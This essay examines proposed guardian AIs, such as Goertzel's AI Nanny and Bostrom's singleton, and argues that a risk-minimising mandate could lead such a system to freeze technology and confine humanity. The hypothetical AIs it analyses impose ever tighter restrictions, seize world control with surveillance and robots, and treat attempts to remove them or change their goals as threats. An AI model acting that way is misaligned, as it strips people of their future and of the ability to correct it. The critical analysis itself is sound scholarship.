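# Overprotection and stagnation under a guardian AI: how a mandate to keep humanity safe could curtail its future

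## What a guardian AI is, and what it could be told to protect

A guardian AI is an AI with the task of protecting humanity from existential risks and the power to do so. Existential risks are dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential for desirable development. Nobody has built a guardian AI. The idea comes from philosophers and AI researchers who expect technology to become dangerous faster than governments learn to control it, and who have asked whether a machine could control it instead.

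Such a system would act on a mandate that specifies what it must protect, how and for how long, and what level of risk it may accept. It could carry out this mandate faithfully, keep everyone alive, and still leave humanity with a far worse future than it might have had, because almost anything new carries some risk and a sufficiently powerful protector could forbid it. This worry adds to those covered in most writing on the dangers of advanced AI, which concerns machines that depart from their makers' intentions or serve the wrong people.

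### Why anyone would want a guardian

The best-known argument for protection on this scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and human motives vary so widely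 that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly hurt them too. Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" well below existential catastrophe, at anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

In Bostrom's leading example, an atomic bomb can be made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real bombs take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, which is over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. Secrecy would only delay the spread of the method, so the remaining defence is to watch everyone closely enough to intercept those few. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears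 a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Dangers that arise between states need a second remedy, global governance strong enough to make every government comply.

Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true or whether these remedies would be desirable on balance. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the supposed trend towards such easy destruction and, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), also stresses the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. A longer reply, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that empowering a global government would probably raise existential risk overall. Nothing in the hypothesis itself requires a halt to technology. Bostrom wants the remedies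 so that invention can go on, a point that matters a good deal for guardians but tends to get lost in this dispute. With both remedies in place, he thinks, most vulnerabilities would be under control and research could safely continue, and the policing would need to suppress only acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns.

A body that could police every individual and overrule every state would be close to what Bostrom had earlier called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave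 people alone, so that they would hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy.

When one country stagnates, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign technology comes in, and reformers can use more successful neighbours as a model. A world under a single guardian has no rivals or neighbours to correct it in these ways. Bostrom adds that advanced surveillance and other security technologies might keep a singleton stable for ever, in which case an error in its mandate could last just as long.

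### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) sketched a guardian of this kind, which he called the "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, both online and physical, and would control a massive contingent of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its job would be to keep things stable while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far beyond the human level transforms the world. Goertzel deliberately chose a name that implies a temporary role, since a nanny leaves once the children have grown up.

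He argues from five premises. First, halting the exponential advance of technology is not feasible. Second, as technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, humans become less able to monitor what everyone is developing and to prevent disasters. Fourth, an AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a system with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

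Goertzel marks that last premise as the only normative one. Without it, the other four would support a guardian that never stepped down. The claim that nobody can halt technology would also stop being true once the Nanny began to operate, since a machine that watches every laboratory and commands the robots could halt any technology. From then on, only the value judgement could prevent a permanent halt, and only so far as the machine's goals expressed it.

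Goertzel proposes seven of those goals:

- a strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own general intelligence;
- a duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
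- a strong inhibition against actions whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
- a duty to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Of the Nanny's duties, preventing threatening technologies is the one that could freeze development, because it applies to any invention that would get in the Nanny's way. Many inventions might, most obviously a rival AI, but also encryption that blocks its surveillance or implants that make people much cleverer. When a critic asks how the Nanny would spot a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. He also writes that keeping this superiority over humans for the 200 years would be part of its goals. The comparison works only while the gap in intelligence stays wide. To keep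 the Nanny safe, Goertzel bars it from raising its own intelligence quickly, so its main way of preserving the gap would be to hold people back.

Several of the other goals would limit a freeze, to varying degrees. Abolishing disease and scarcity takes a good deal of new technology, so the freeze could hardly be total. The inhibition tied to majority opinion would block a ban that most people would hate, but not one that only a large minority opposed. After several generations under the guardian, people might not miss what they had never had. The duty of open-mindedness concerns misinterpretation, so the guardian would have no clear duty to consider a complaint that it had understood its goals correctly but the goals were bad.

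The remaining clause, the hand-over within 200 years, is the only one that turns Goertzel's objection to permanent constraint into an instruction. He calls the number somewhat arbitrary. If people solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he replies that a little patience is a virtue. To the critic who asks what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, he answers only "Oops." If people had still not solved the problems after 200 years, one obvious possibility, he says, would be to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Enough relaunches would amount to the permanent constraint he rejects, so the details of a mandate's expiry date matter a good deal. His follow-up paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), considers both a Nanny built to delay the Singularity until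 people understand it better and one built to forestall it eternally. The discussion site LessWrong, in its entry on the proposal, says the Nanny could end after a fixed time, once certain conditions hold, or never.

The same entry reports an objection by the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals remain good for humans however intelligent it becomes. This challenges Goertzel's claim that the Nanny is much easier to build. If they are right, anyone able to build a dependable guardian is probably close to building something better, which weakens the case for accepting a Nanny. The objection does not address how a dependable guardian would behave once built.

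### Narrower and wider mandates

Goertzel's seven goals are one mandate among many. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark co-founded. Three of the futures include something like a guardian.

The "gatekeeper" has the narrowest task, which is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. That can still require a great deal of interference. People in this scenario have helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence, and some have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied". This is presumably because many lines of research, if followed far enough, lead towards superintelligence or the means of building it, so a guardian that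 must prevent it forever has to stop each of them at some point.

Tegmark's "protector god" has a much wider aim, to maximise human happiness, but may use only means that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt its existence. Because the restriction protects only the feeling of control, a hidden guardian could steer a generation away from some branch of physics, and the would-be physicists would believe they had simply lost interest. The "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Conn's summary gives the zookeeper no protective purpose, so it is not strictly a guardian, but its world would satisfy a mandate that required only the survival of the species.

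None of these sketches specifies how much risk the guardian may leave in place. Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability" in policing but gives no figure. If the mandate doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, the guardian could be led to keep removing risk for as long as it finds any.

Opinions differ even on whether the likely result would be bad. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) rank outcomes on five levels, from a single surviving human up to a superintelligence that achieves the greatest possible good. They expect an AI Nanny to fall on the fourth level, "Better now", in which civilisation keeps almost its present form while AI cures diseases, slows ageing, prevents crime and perhaps achieves interstellar travel. They count this as acceptable, and compared with the present it plainly is, but keeping civilisation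 almost as it is now could be a very large loss compared with everything humanity might have become.

### How a working guardian could fail

The second measure is part of the definition of an existential catastrophe, which is any event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. In 2013 Bostrom sorted such catastrophes into four classes, which he defined in terms of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

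| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them |

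People can live comfortably through permanent stagnation, so a guardian AI whose mandate covers only survival would have no reason to avoid it. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, as he does extinction, though that classification is disputed. If he is right, a guardian could cause one existential catastrophe while preventing another.

This would be a bad outcome from a system that correctly pursues the goal its makers gave it. Goertzel's replies to his critics help distinguish it from more familiar failures. In misalignment, the machine pursues something other than what its makers intended, as when the Nanny misreads its goals and, having also misread its duty to be open-minded, won't listen to anyone who points out the error. In capture, the machine serves the wrong people; its developers might hide an override that makes it obey only them. In breakdown, the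 machine fails to do its job, for instance when a group evades its surveillance and builds a rival AI. Suppose instead that the Nanny works as designed. People learn in its twentieth year how to create a safe superintelligence, and the machine, as instructed, holds the world back for another 180 years. An inspector who checked its code and loyalties would find nothing to repair, because the fault lies in the mandate. Better engineering would not help, since a more capable guardian enforces a bad mandate more thoroughly.

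A guardian AI could curtail humanity's future in four main ways. It could freeze technology, as a duty like Goertzel's might require. It could confine people to Earth. By Bostrom's definition, a terrestrial world government stops being a singleton once independent space colonies exist, so a guardian whose protection depends on having no rivals has a reason to forbid them. It could fix the human form, since greatly enhanced people would be harder to supervise. And it could fix morality, perhaps without being told to. Bostrom notes that people who believe everything they do is on the record may become blandly conventional, and that ubiquitous surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on all aspects of life. Frozen technology is permanent stagnation almost by definition, and confinement to one planet may lead to it too. A fixed human form or a fixed morality fits better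 under flawed realisation, because a civilisation could master every feasible technology and still be unable to change its members' form or its values.

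## Whether a safe but permanently limited civilisation is a catastrophe

People living under a guardian that had frozen technology could be healthy, safe from war and fairly content, and so could all their descendants. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom nevertheless counts such a future as an existential catastrophe because it falls short of what humanity could otherwise have become.

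### The argument from lost value

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technologically mature civilisation could produce outcomes of very great value.
2. Permanent stagnation rules those outcomes out for good.
3. The best that a stagnant civilisation could achieve is small by comparison.
4. So permanent stagnation, like extinction, destroys most of the value that the future could have held.

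In support of the first premise, Bostrom points to the astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives that mature technology could make possible. It would get more value out of a given amount of matter and energy, and space colonisation would bring far more of both within reach. He calls the loss of this opportunity enormous, but only "prima facie". The qualification matters because mature technology would not guarantee great outcomes and could also produce suffering on a huge scale, which stagnation would prevent. The argument therefore works only if the good possibilities outweigh the bad ones, and someone who thinks preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness may not accept that they do.

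The comparison also assumes a particular view of why extinction is bad. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes that people who call early extinction an existential catastrophe are thinking mainly of its effects across the whole future, and less of the harm done in the event itself. She considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. One of her examples is climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. A guardian that kept humanity small and Earthbound would have a similar effect. Everyone alive might live well, and the loss would lie mostly in the people who never existed.

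In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. According to the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them: none ("undesired"), some ("enforced") or most ("desired").

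A guardian could sustain any of the three kinds of dystopia. An undesired dystopia normally survives because people cannot coordinate to change a system they all hate, but under a guardian they might coordinate perfectly and still fail to change it. A desired dystopia could arise if people raised under the guardian's limits came to like them.

Still, "little or no value" is a harsh description of a peaceful and comfortable world, and whether it fits depends on one's moral theory. The same EA Forum entry points out that under classical utilitarianism, even a world where everyone lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might be a dystopia if it were permanent, because most of the attainable value would go unrealised. Some readers will accept this conclusion, while others will see it as a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism.

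Ord himself told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, that if people take to heart the idea that humanity can't fail even once, their institutions might "protectively overreach". Humanity's potential would then shrink in a different way, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Whether stagnation could last

The second premise requires the stagnation to be permanent, and without some special cause it probably wouldn't be. Bostrom's 2013 paper distinguishes a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and a plateau, in which progress levels off far below maturity. He argues that the longer a plateau or cycle lasts, the more likely it is that something will disrupt it, after which civilisation either resumes progress towards maturity or collapses and perhaps goes extinct. If the chance of disruption is 1 per cent per century,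 a plateau has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and a less than one in 20,000 chance of lasting a hundred thousand.

A permanent plateau needs something to hold it in place, and Bostrom's example is a stable global regime that blocks technological change. A guardian AI with a broad enough mandate would be such a regime. It would prevent the wars and pandemics that set civilisation back, but its ban on dangerous inventions would also block many that advance it. Human regimes weaken when successors quarrel, officials lose their conviction or old rules go unenforced, but a machine with fixed goals need not have any of these problems.

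Even so, permanence is a demanding standard. A plateau would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if the risk of disruption were no more than about one in 14,000 per century. No human institution has existed long enough to demonstrate that kind of stability, and whether a machine could achieve it is an open question.

The people living through the freeze could not settle the question either. Greaves points out that an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover might prove short-lived, however permanent it looked. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody at the time could be certain that they were in one. She also considers definitions based on the loss of expected value, which weight each possible future by its probability. Under these definitions, a guardian could do great damage even if its freeze might end. If the freeze has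 a 10 per cent chance of never ending, and permanent stagnation is about as bad as extinction, then installing the guardian is about as bad as accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction. To be worth installing, it would have to reduce extinction risk by more than 10 percentage points.

### Views on which less is lost

On a narrow person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, which makes it hard to identify anyone harmed by a freeze. Derek Parfit raises this difficulty in *Reasons and Persons*, which Robert Adams reviews in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989). Any policy with large effects on the world changes who has children with whom and when. Parfit estimates that within three centuries, nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. People born in the fourth century of a guardian's freeze would therefore not have been better off without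 it, because they would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, the freeze has not harmed them on the whole.

People alive when the freeze began could complain, for instance if it denied them treatments that would have added decades to their lives, but extinction would kill them. On the narrow view, comfortable stagnation is therefore much less bad than extinction, and the comparison in the argument's conclusion fails.

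The narrow view also implies that the present generation is permitted to use up natural resources at the expense of people in the distant future, which seems obviously wrong to Adams and Parfit. One way to avoid this conclusion is to accept that a person can benefit from being brought into existence, which Adams thinks is obviously correct. But he adds that the resulting principles differ little in practice from ones about total or average well-being. If the total matters, stagnation is an enormous loss because the lost lives count again, but if the average matters, it is a great loss only if people in a mature civilisation would live much better lives.

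A different challenge is that extra lives add value only up to a limit. Adams finds this plausible and would base the limit on population size. If there were only a few tens of thousands of people, he thinks adding more with worthwhile lives would probably be good. But he put the existing population at four billion, and found it hard to see how adding more people "just to be vessels for additional happiness" would improve the outcome. Parfit argues that no such limit is tenable. If Adams is right, a frozen Earth with eight billion people already has most of the value that population size can provide.

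A ceiling on total value supports the case for the guardian only if humanity can get near it without mature technology. Suppose that *N* lives over all of history realise a fraction *N*/(*N* + *K*) of the greatest possible value, where *K* is the number of lives needed to reach half of it. A stagnant world of ten billion people, each living a hundred years, would contain a hundred trillion lives in a million years. If *K* is a hundred billion, roughly the number of people born so far, the stagnant world realises 99.9 per cent of the possible value. If *K* is a billion billion, it realises about 0.01 per cent. Value is bounded in both cases, but stagnation is harmless only in the first. A limit on the value of adding more lives also doesn't limit how good each life could be, and mature technology might improve lives a great deal.

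Adams himself suggests that ethics about the future should treat humanity's future as a huge network of connected projects to which people in general are already committed, rather than rank whole futures by the welfare they contain. These projects include the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the "potentially endless quests" for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. On his view, people have reason to pursue or avoid a policy to the extent that it helps or hinders these projects.

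Bostrom quotes this passage in 2013 and infers that Adams's view also gives a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophe, which would end the project or drastically limit it. The inference is plainly right for extinction but holds only in part for stagnation. A technological freeze would cut off much of science, certainly the parts that need new instruments or lead towards dangerous capabilities, but families, music, philosophy and the pursuit of justice could all go on. Adams also cares about continuity, the way a later society grows out of an earlier one, and a sudden leap to mature technology might damage that more than a slow and limited history would. His view supports serious regret about a freeze, but hardly supports judging it comparable to extinction.

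Adams adds that beings from another planet who understood something of the human project would owe it respect. A guardian AI would be in much the same position, and it would show the project little respect if it kept people alive but closed down some of their oldest pursuits.

### Chosen and imposed limits

Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation, survival without ever reaching technological maturity, is purely descriptive. It leaves open whether people are happy, whether they chose their situation and whether they could still change it. Four cases show how much these last two questions matter:

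| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen** | Each generation votes on whether to keep the limits | One generation votes for limits that no later generation can lift |
| **Imposed** | The guardian sets the limits, and people can later lift them | The guardian sets limits that nobody can ever lift |

Suppose that every generation votes freely to keep its technology modest, and none ever changes its mind. This civilisation never reaches technological maturity, so it has stagnated permanently. But any generation could have resumed development, so it is odd to say that anything destroyed humanity's potential. Bostrom's description of stagnation therefore fits this case but his general definition of existential catastrophe does not, because the description concerns what happens and the definition concerns what remains possible. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing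 assumptions*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that much of the field's vocabulary is misleading, and the complaint has some force here. Calling the voters' world a catastrophe assumes that they were wrong about what to value. A strict utilitarian will accept that assumption, since the value is lost whoever gave it up, but anyone who cares more about humanity's control over its own future will not.

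The case is different if a single generation makes the choice and instructs a guardian to enforce it for ever. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants but fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to do so. Parfit suggests that she might rightly refuse to release him later. Adams imagines an arch-conservative young couple who make the same arrangement to stop themselves from ever giving land away, and who both become liberals in middle age. He thinks that the wife should not feel bound. If she had instead made the promise to her father-in-law, who has since died, Adams thinks she would and should feel some obligation, but the good of giving away the land might override it.

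Later generations might owe some respect to the wishes of a guardian's founders, but they would also need to be able to override those wishes. A guardian that enforced the founders' choice for ever would remove that ability. After a century or so, everyone who had voted on the limit would be dead, and it would be imposed on people who had not chosen it.

Limits that a guardian imposes but people can later lift are not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's account. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counts stifling cultural or religious eras as "endurable", even if they cover the whole world, provided they pass. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would also be endurable in this sense, though he stresses that such disasters can still be extremely horrible. Goertzel's 200-year Nanny belongs in this category if it actually steps down. But people must be able to lift the limits in practice.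 A right to remove the guardian means very little if the guardian treats every attempt to do so as a threat to humanity's safety.

The comparison with extinction is strongest when the guardian imposes limits that nobody can ever lift. In the same paper, Bostrom calls a harm "terminal" if it annihilates its victims or irreversibly cripples them, radically reducing their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for a single person include death and a lifetime prison sentence. A humane and comfortable prison is better than a brutal one, but the inmates still cannot leave. Because this definition refers to people's aspirations, it gives some weight to choice, unlike the later definition of stagnation. People who want exactly the life the guardian allows have lost much less, at least until a descendant wants something else.

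### How much survival alone secures

The loss could be anything from slight to nearly total, though the arguments above treat catastrophe as a matter of yes or no. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) estimates that survival alone would probably bring only a small fraction of the value the future could have had. He gives this estimate in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduces *Better Futures*, his essay series for the research organisation Forethought. In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as making survival more likely, because the potential gain is larger and fewer people are working on it. He concedes that progress is probably harder.

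*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), a supplement to the series, approximates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*, where *S* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Someone who thinks a comfortable but stagnant world is almost worthless compared with what was possible will count it as a failure to survive, while someone who thinks it is moderately good will count it as survival with a low *F*.

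Suppose the second way of counting is right, and *S* without a guardian would be 80 per cent. A perfect guardian raises it to 100 per cent, which multiplies the expected value by 1.25. If its restrictions reduce *F* by more than a fifth, humanity would do better without it. If *S* were only 20 per cent, the guardian could reduce *F* by up to four-fifths without lowering the expected value. How much restriction counts as overprotection therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without the guardian. The calculation somewhat understates the guardian's value, because *S* covers only this century, and protection against later dangers would raise *F* and offset some of the loss.

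The outcomes behind an average like *F* can also be very uneven. *F* might be 10 per cent of the greatest possible value because humanity has one chance in ten of a nearly ideal future and otherwise achieves almost nothing. A guardian that guaranteed a pleasant but stagnant world worth 2 per cent would then improve the outcome in nine cases out of ten while cutting *F* by four-fifths. Someone who maximises expected value would reject that trade, but a more cautious person could reasonably accept it.

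## Why a goal of minimising risk leads to ever tighter restriction

A guardian AI can weigh safety against lost possibilities only if its mandate includes both. The simplest mandate, to make the probability of human extinction as low as possible, includes only safety. Under that mandate, any restriction that lowers the probability at all counts as an improvement, whatever people lose by it.

Suppose, for illustration, that extinction risk starts at 2 per cent a century and that each new restriction halves the remaining risk. The first ban removes one percentage point, while the twentieth removes about one chance in 52 million. Even if the two bans burden people equally, the guardian has a reason to impose both, and then to look for a twenty-first. It stops only when no further restriction would reduce the risk. That could take a very long time, since nobody can be completely certain that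 an unfamiliar line of research is harmless.

Adding freedom or happiness to the mandate as a secondary goal would barely help. If safety always comes first, the secondary goal matters only when two policies carry exactly the same risk, which will hardly ever happen. A more intelligent guardian could be even more restrictive, because it could identify more of the unlikely ways an ordinary activity, such as teaching microbiology, might lead to disaster. The goal of minimising risk does rule out restrictions that increase the danger of extinction, as some bans on technology might, but it sets no other limit on restriction.

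### The rule in early science fiction

Science-fiction writers explored this kind of rule long before anyone proposed an AI Nanny. The best-known version is in Isaac Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), a story about robots that obey three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, "through inaction", to let them come to harm. A robot could comply with the ban on injury by standing still, but the inaction clause adds an open-ended duty to intervene, with no minimum size of harm and no exception for risks that people choose to take. The Second Law requires robots to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, so someone in danger cannot order the robot to leave.

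Deleting the inaction clause creates a different problem, which Asimov explored in "Little Lost Robot". People in the story work near low doses of radiation that are reasonably safe for them but ruinous for robots, and the robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues. The makers therefore build some robots without the clause. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it. A guardian AI could not do without the clause, because its whole job is to prevent harm from other sources.

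Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which applies the same rule to humanity as a whole and comes close to a guardian's mandate. In his novel *Foundation and Earth*, a robot admits that the law never worked in practice, because robots can estimate an injury to a person but not to humanity, which is an abstraction. A designer facing this problem might replace "harm to humanity" with "extinction", which is much easier to define but leaves out most of what people would count as harm.

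Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) takes a protective rule to its extreme. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. When Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, drives through a stop light, a humanoid helping the police tells him that driving is "really much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that the town will need no police once every human being is "completely supervised". The humanoids go on to prohibit suicide and to lobotomise people who resist, so that they can live happily. Underhill ends the story with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

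Kirkus Reviews describes the world of *The Humanoids*, the novel Williamson developed from the story, as one that forbids anything "dangerous, exciting, or new". A strict safety rule tends to count against anything untried, even if it is harmless, because a protector has more evidence about familiar things.

The humanoids' directive is wider than a guardian's would be. A guardian that minimised only extinction risk would let Underhill drive and would concentrate on laboratories, reactors and computers. But it would have no more reason to value a scientist's freedom to experiment than the humanoids have to value Underhill's freedom to drive. A story is not evidence of how real machines will behave, but the humanoids in this one are following their directive, not malfunctioning.

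### Whether a cleverer guardian would know better

One objection is that a superintelligent guardian would never make the crude mistake of taking its instruction literally. It would understand language and history better than any human, so it would know that the people who asked for protection also hoped to keep doing science, having adventures and driving cars.

But a guardian could know what its makers meant without aiming to do it. A tax adviser may know exactly what a legislature hoped to achieve with a new law and use that knowledge to find a way round it. A guardian would likewise use its knowledge of its makers' wishes to pursue whatever goal it actually had. If that goal were the lowest possible extinction risk, and the guardian knew that people would hate a ban on biology, it would use that knowledge mainly to prepare for protests.

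*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, makes the related argument that an immortal human dictator with complete and lasting power might not work out what is morally valuable and promote it. He might learn what is valuable "and simply not care". If moral knowledge were bound to change his motives, he could choose never to acquire it, to keep his original preferences.

A guardian's makers might build in a similar resistance to change. Goertzel's Nanny has an inhibition against modifying its own goals. This guards against its values drifting, but it would also discourage the Nanny from replacing a bad goal even after it understood why the goal was bad. In Williamson's story, the inventor Sledge designs the humanoids so that nobody can exploit them, and he cannot stop them either when he realises what he has done.

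The objection is stronger if the makers build the guardian to act on its best understanding of what they meant, since greater intelligence should then lead to better behaviour. But the makers may never have decided how much extinction risk they would accept for the chance to settle other stars, in which case there would be no intention for the guardian to discover. Or they may have meant exactly what they wrote. A government that commissioned a guardian after a pandemic had killed hundreds of millions of people might sincerely want the lowest risk possible, whatever people had to give up for it, and a guardian that understood this perfectly would still keep tightening its restrictions.

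### Four goals compared

Minimising extinction risk is only one way to make safety a goal. Let *E* stand for extinction and *C* for any existential catastrophe, including permanent stagnation. A guardian that has to choose between policies could follow any of four rules:

- Minimise extinction risk: choose the policy with the lowest probability of *E*.
- Maximin: find the worst outcome that each policy could lead to, and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.
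- Risk cap: allow any policy for which the probability of *E* is no higher than a stated level.
- Maxipok: choose the policy with the highest probability of avoiding *C*.

Bostrom proposes maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. The name is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule differs from minimising risk mainly in counting some futures in which everyone survives as failures.

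Bostrom's 2013 paper rejects maximin, which looks like the most cautious of the four, because it can lead to recklessness. Nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. For all anyone knows, a collapse of the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago is about to reach Earth, and no policy could stop it. Imminent extinction is therefore the worst possible outcome of every policy. Maximin then favours the policy that would be best if extinction were about to happen, which implies that everyone should start partying, a conclusion Bostrom finds tempting but implausible.

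### Three policies

A made-up example comparing three policies over ten centuries shows how much the rules can differ. Under open development, anyone may pursue any technology. Under licensed development, the guardian permits dangerous research only with safeguards, which makes progress slower and safer. Under a freeze, it permits no new technology. The example assumes that extinction risk disappears once humanity reaches technological maturity.

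| Policy | Extinction risk per century | Centuries to maturity | Total extinction risk | Chance of reaching maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | 2% | 5 | 9.6% | 90% |
| Licensed development | 0.2% | 10 | 2.0% | 98% |
| Freeze | 0.01% | Never arrives | 0.1% | 0% |

The totals come from multiplying the chances of surviving each century. Under open development, humanity has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each century, so its chance of surviving five is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent.

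A guardian that minimises extinction risk chooses the freeze, which has the lowest total risk at 0.1 per cent. It gives no weight to the 98 per cent chance of maturity under licensing.

Extinction is possible under all three policies, so strict maximin gives the guardian no reason to prefer any of them on safety grounds. The makers could try to repair the rule by telling the guardian to ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 per cent. The worst remaining outcome of the freeze would then be comfortable stagnation, while the worst outcome of the other two policies would still be extinction. If stagnation is better than extinction, the repaired rule leads to the freeze as well.

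A cap of 5 per cent on the total rules out open development but permits both licensing and the freeze. The guardian then needs a second rule to choose between them, such as a duty to prefer the less restrictive policy. A cap of 1 per cent permits only the freeze, so a strict cap can have the same result as minimising, and much depends on who sets the figure. The period also matters, because licensing would be well within a 1 per cent cap that applied to each century separately.

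Under maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome, the best policy in the table is licensing. The freeze is the safest policy, but it guarantees permanent stagnation, so it has no chance of an acceptable outcome.

The minimiser's choice depends on how far ahead it looks. The risk under a freeze is tiny but never ends, and after about 200 centuries its total would overtake the 2.0 per cent risk of licensing. A guardian that minimised extinction risk over a much longer period would therefore choose licensing, as the safest route to a condition without risk. One that minimised risk a century at a time would choose the freeze, then face the same comparison a century later and choose it again. This could continue for ever, even though the long-run risk would be higher. The far-sighted guardian's choice also depends heavily on maturity being safe. If a mature civilisation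 still ran a 0.02 per cent risk each century, twice the risk under the freeze, the freeze would have the lower total over any finite period.

Maxipok can also lead to great caution. If the guardian could cut the risk to 0.02 per cent a century by stretching development over 50 centuries, the total risk would be 1.0 per cent. A guardian following maxipok would therefore choose this over ordinary licensing, even though humanity would reach maturity 4,000 years later. Unlike a minimiser, it would eventually have to let development finish.

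### Deciding which outcomes are acceptable

The freeze scores zero under maxipok only because permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks a safe and comfortable world is good enough would put the freeze's chance of an acceptable outcome over the ten centuries at 99.9 per cent, and would then choose it under maxipok. The rule shifts the difficulty from measuring risk to deciding which futures are acceptable, a disputed question that the guardian's makers would have to settle before they switched it on.

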